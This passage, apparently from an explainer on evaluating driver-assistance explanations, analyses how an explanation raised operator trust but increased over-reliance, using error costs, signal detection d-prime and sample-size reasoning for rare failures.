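| Right suggestions accepted | 720 of 900 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

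Operators caught a third fewer failures with the explanation (last row), even though the company could truthfully announce that the explanation had raised both trust and accuracy. Under-reliance fell from 20% to 10%, while over-reliance rose from 40% to 60%. Overall accuracy still improved because right suggestions were nine times as common as wrong ones. An operator who accepted every suggestion would have scored 90% and caught no failures.

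Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. The explanation prevented 90 needless rejections and led operators to miss 20 more failures, so it does more harm than good if a missed failure costs over 4.5 times as much as a needless rejection. If a needless rejection wastes ten seconds and a missed failure blocks a lane for ten minutes:

Time saved: 90 × 10 = 900 seconds

Time lost: 20 × 600 = 12,000 seconds

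The company would also want to know whether operators had become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones or just more willing to accept both. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell them apart with a number called d′:

d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero.

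Control: z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09

Explanation: z(90%) − z(60%) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

The two values are nearly the same, so the explanation mostly made operators more willing to accept whatever the car suggested. The company should redesign the explanation so that operators can check for mistakes more easily.

### When failures are too rare to sample

Explanations of true edge cases are the hardest to test. If a supervising driver meets one surprising failure every 10,000 miles, 86 people would have to drive about 860,000 miles in total to average one failure each. The failures would also differ, so the researchers could hardly compare the two groups.

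Researchers can simulate failures as often as they like, but people who see one every ten minutes will watch more closely than people who haven't seen one for a year. The most realistic test gives each person a long, uneventful drive and then one unexpected failure. Each person then gives only one yes-or-no result, so detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who notice the failure would take about 95 people per group.

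Engineers can replay real failures instead of inventing them, but the logs may identify only the failures that somebody noticed. Motional's cyclist tests, for example, looked like successes at first, so engineers should also review a random sample of events that seemed to go well.

If explanations mislead nobody in a random sample of 100 failures, the true rate of misleading explanations could still be about 3%, because at that rate about one such sample in 20 would contain no misleading explanations. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of failure in the logs, so it would not cover a failure caused by a temporary sign that no car has encountered yet.

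A trial can best approximate unforeseen failures by testing a finished explanation system only on failures that happen afterwards, since its designers can't have prepared for them individually. The company can keep doing this after release by recording each explanation, what the person did next and the cause the engineers eventually found.
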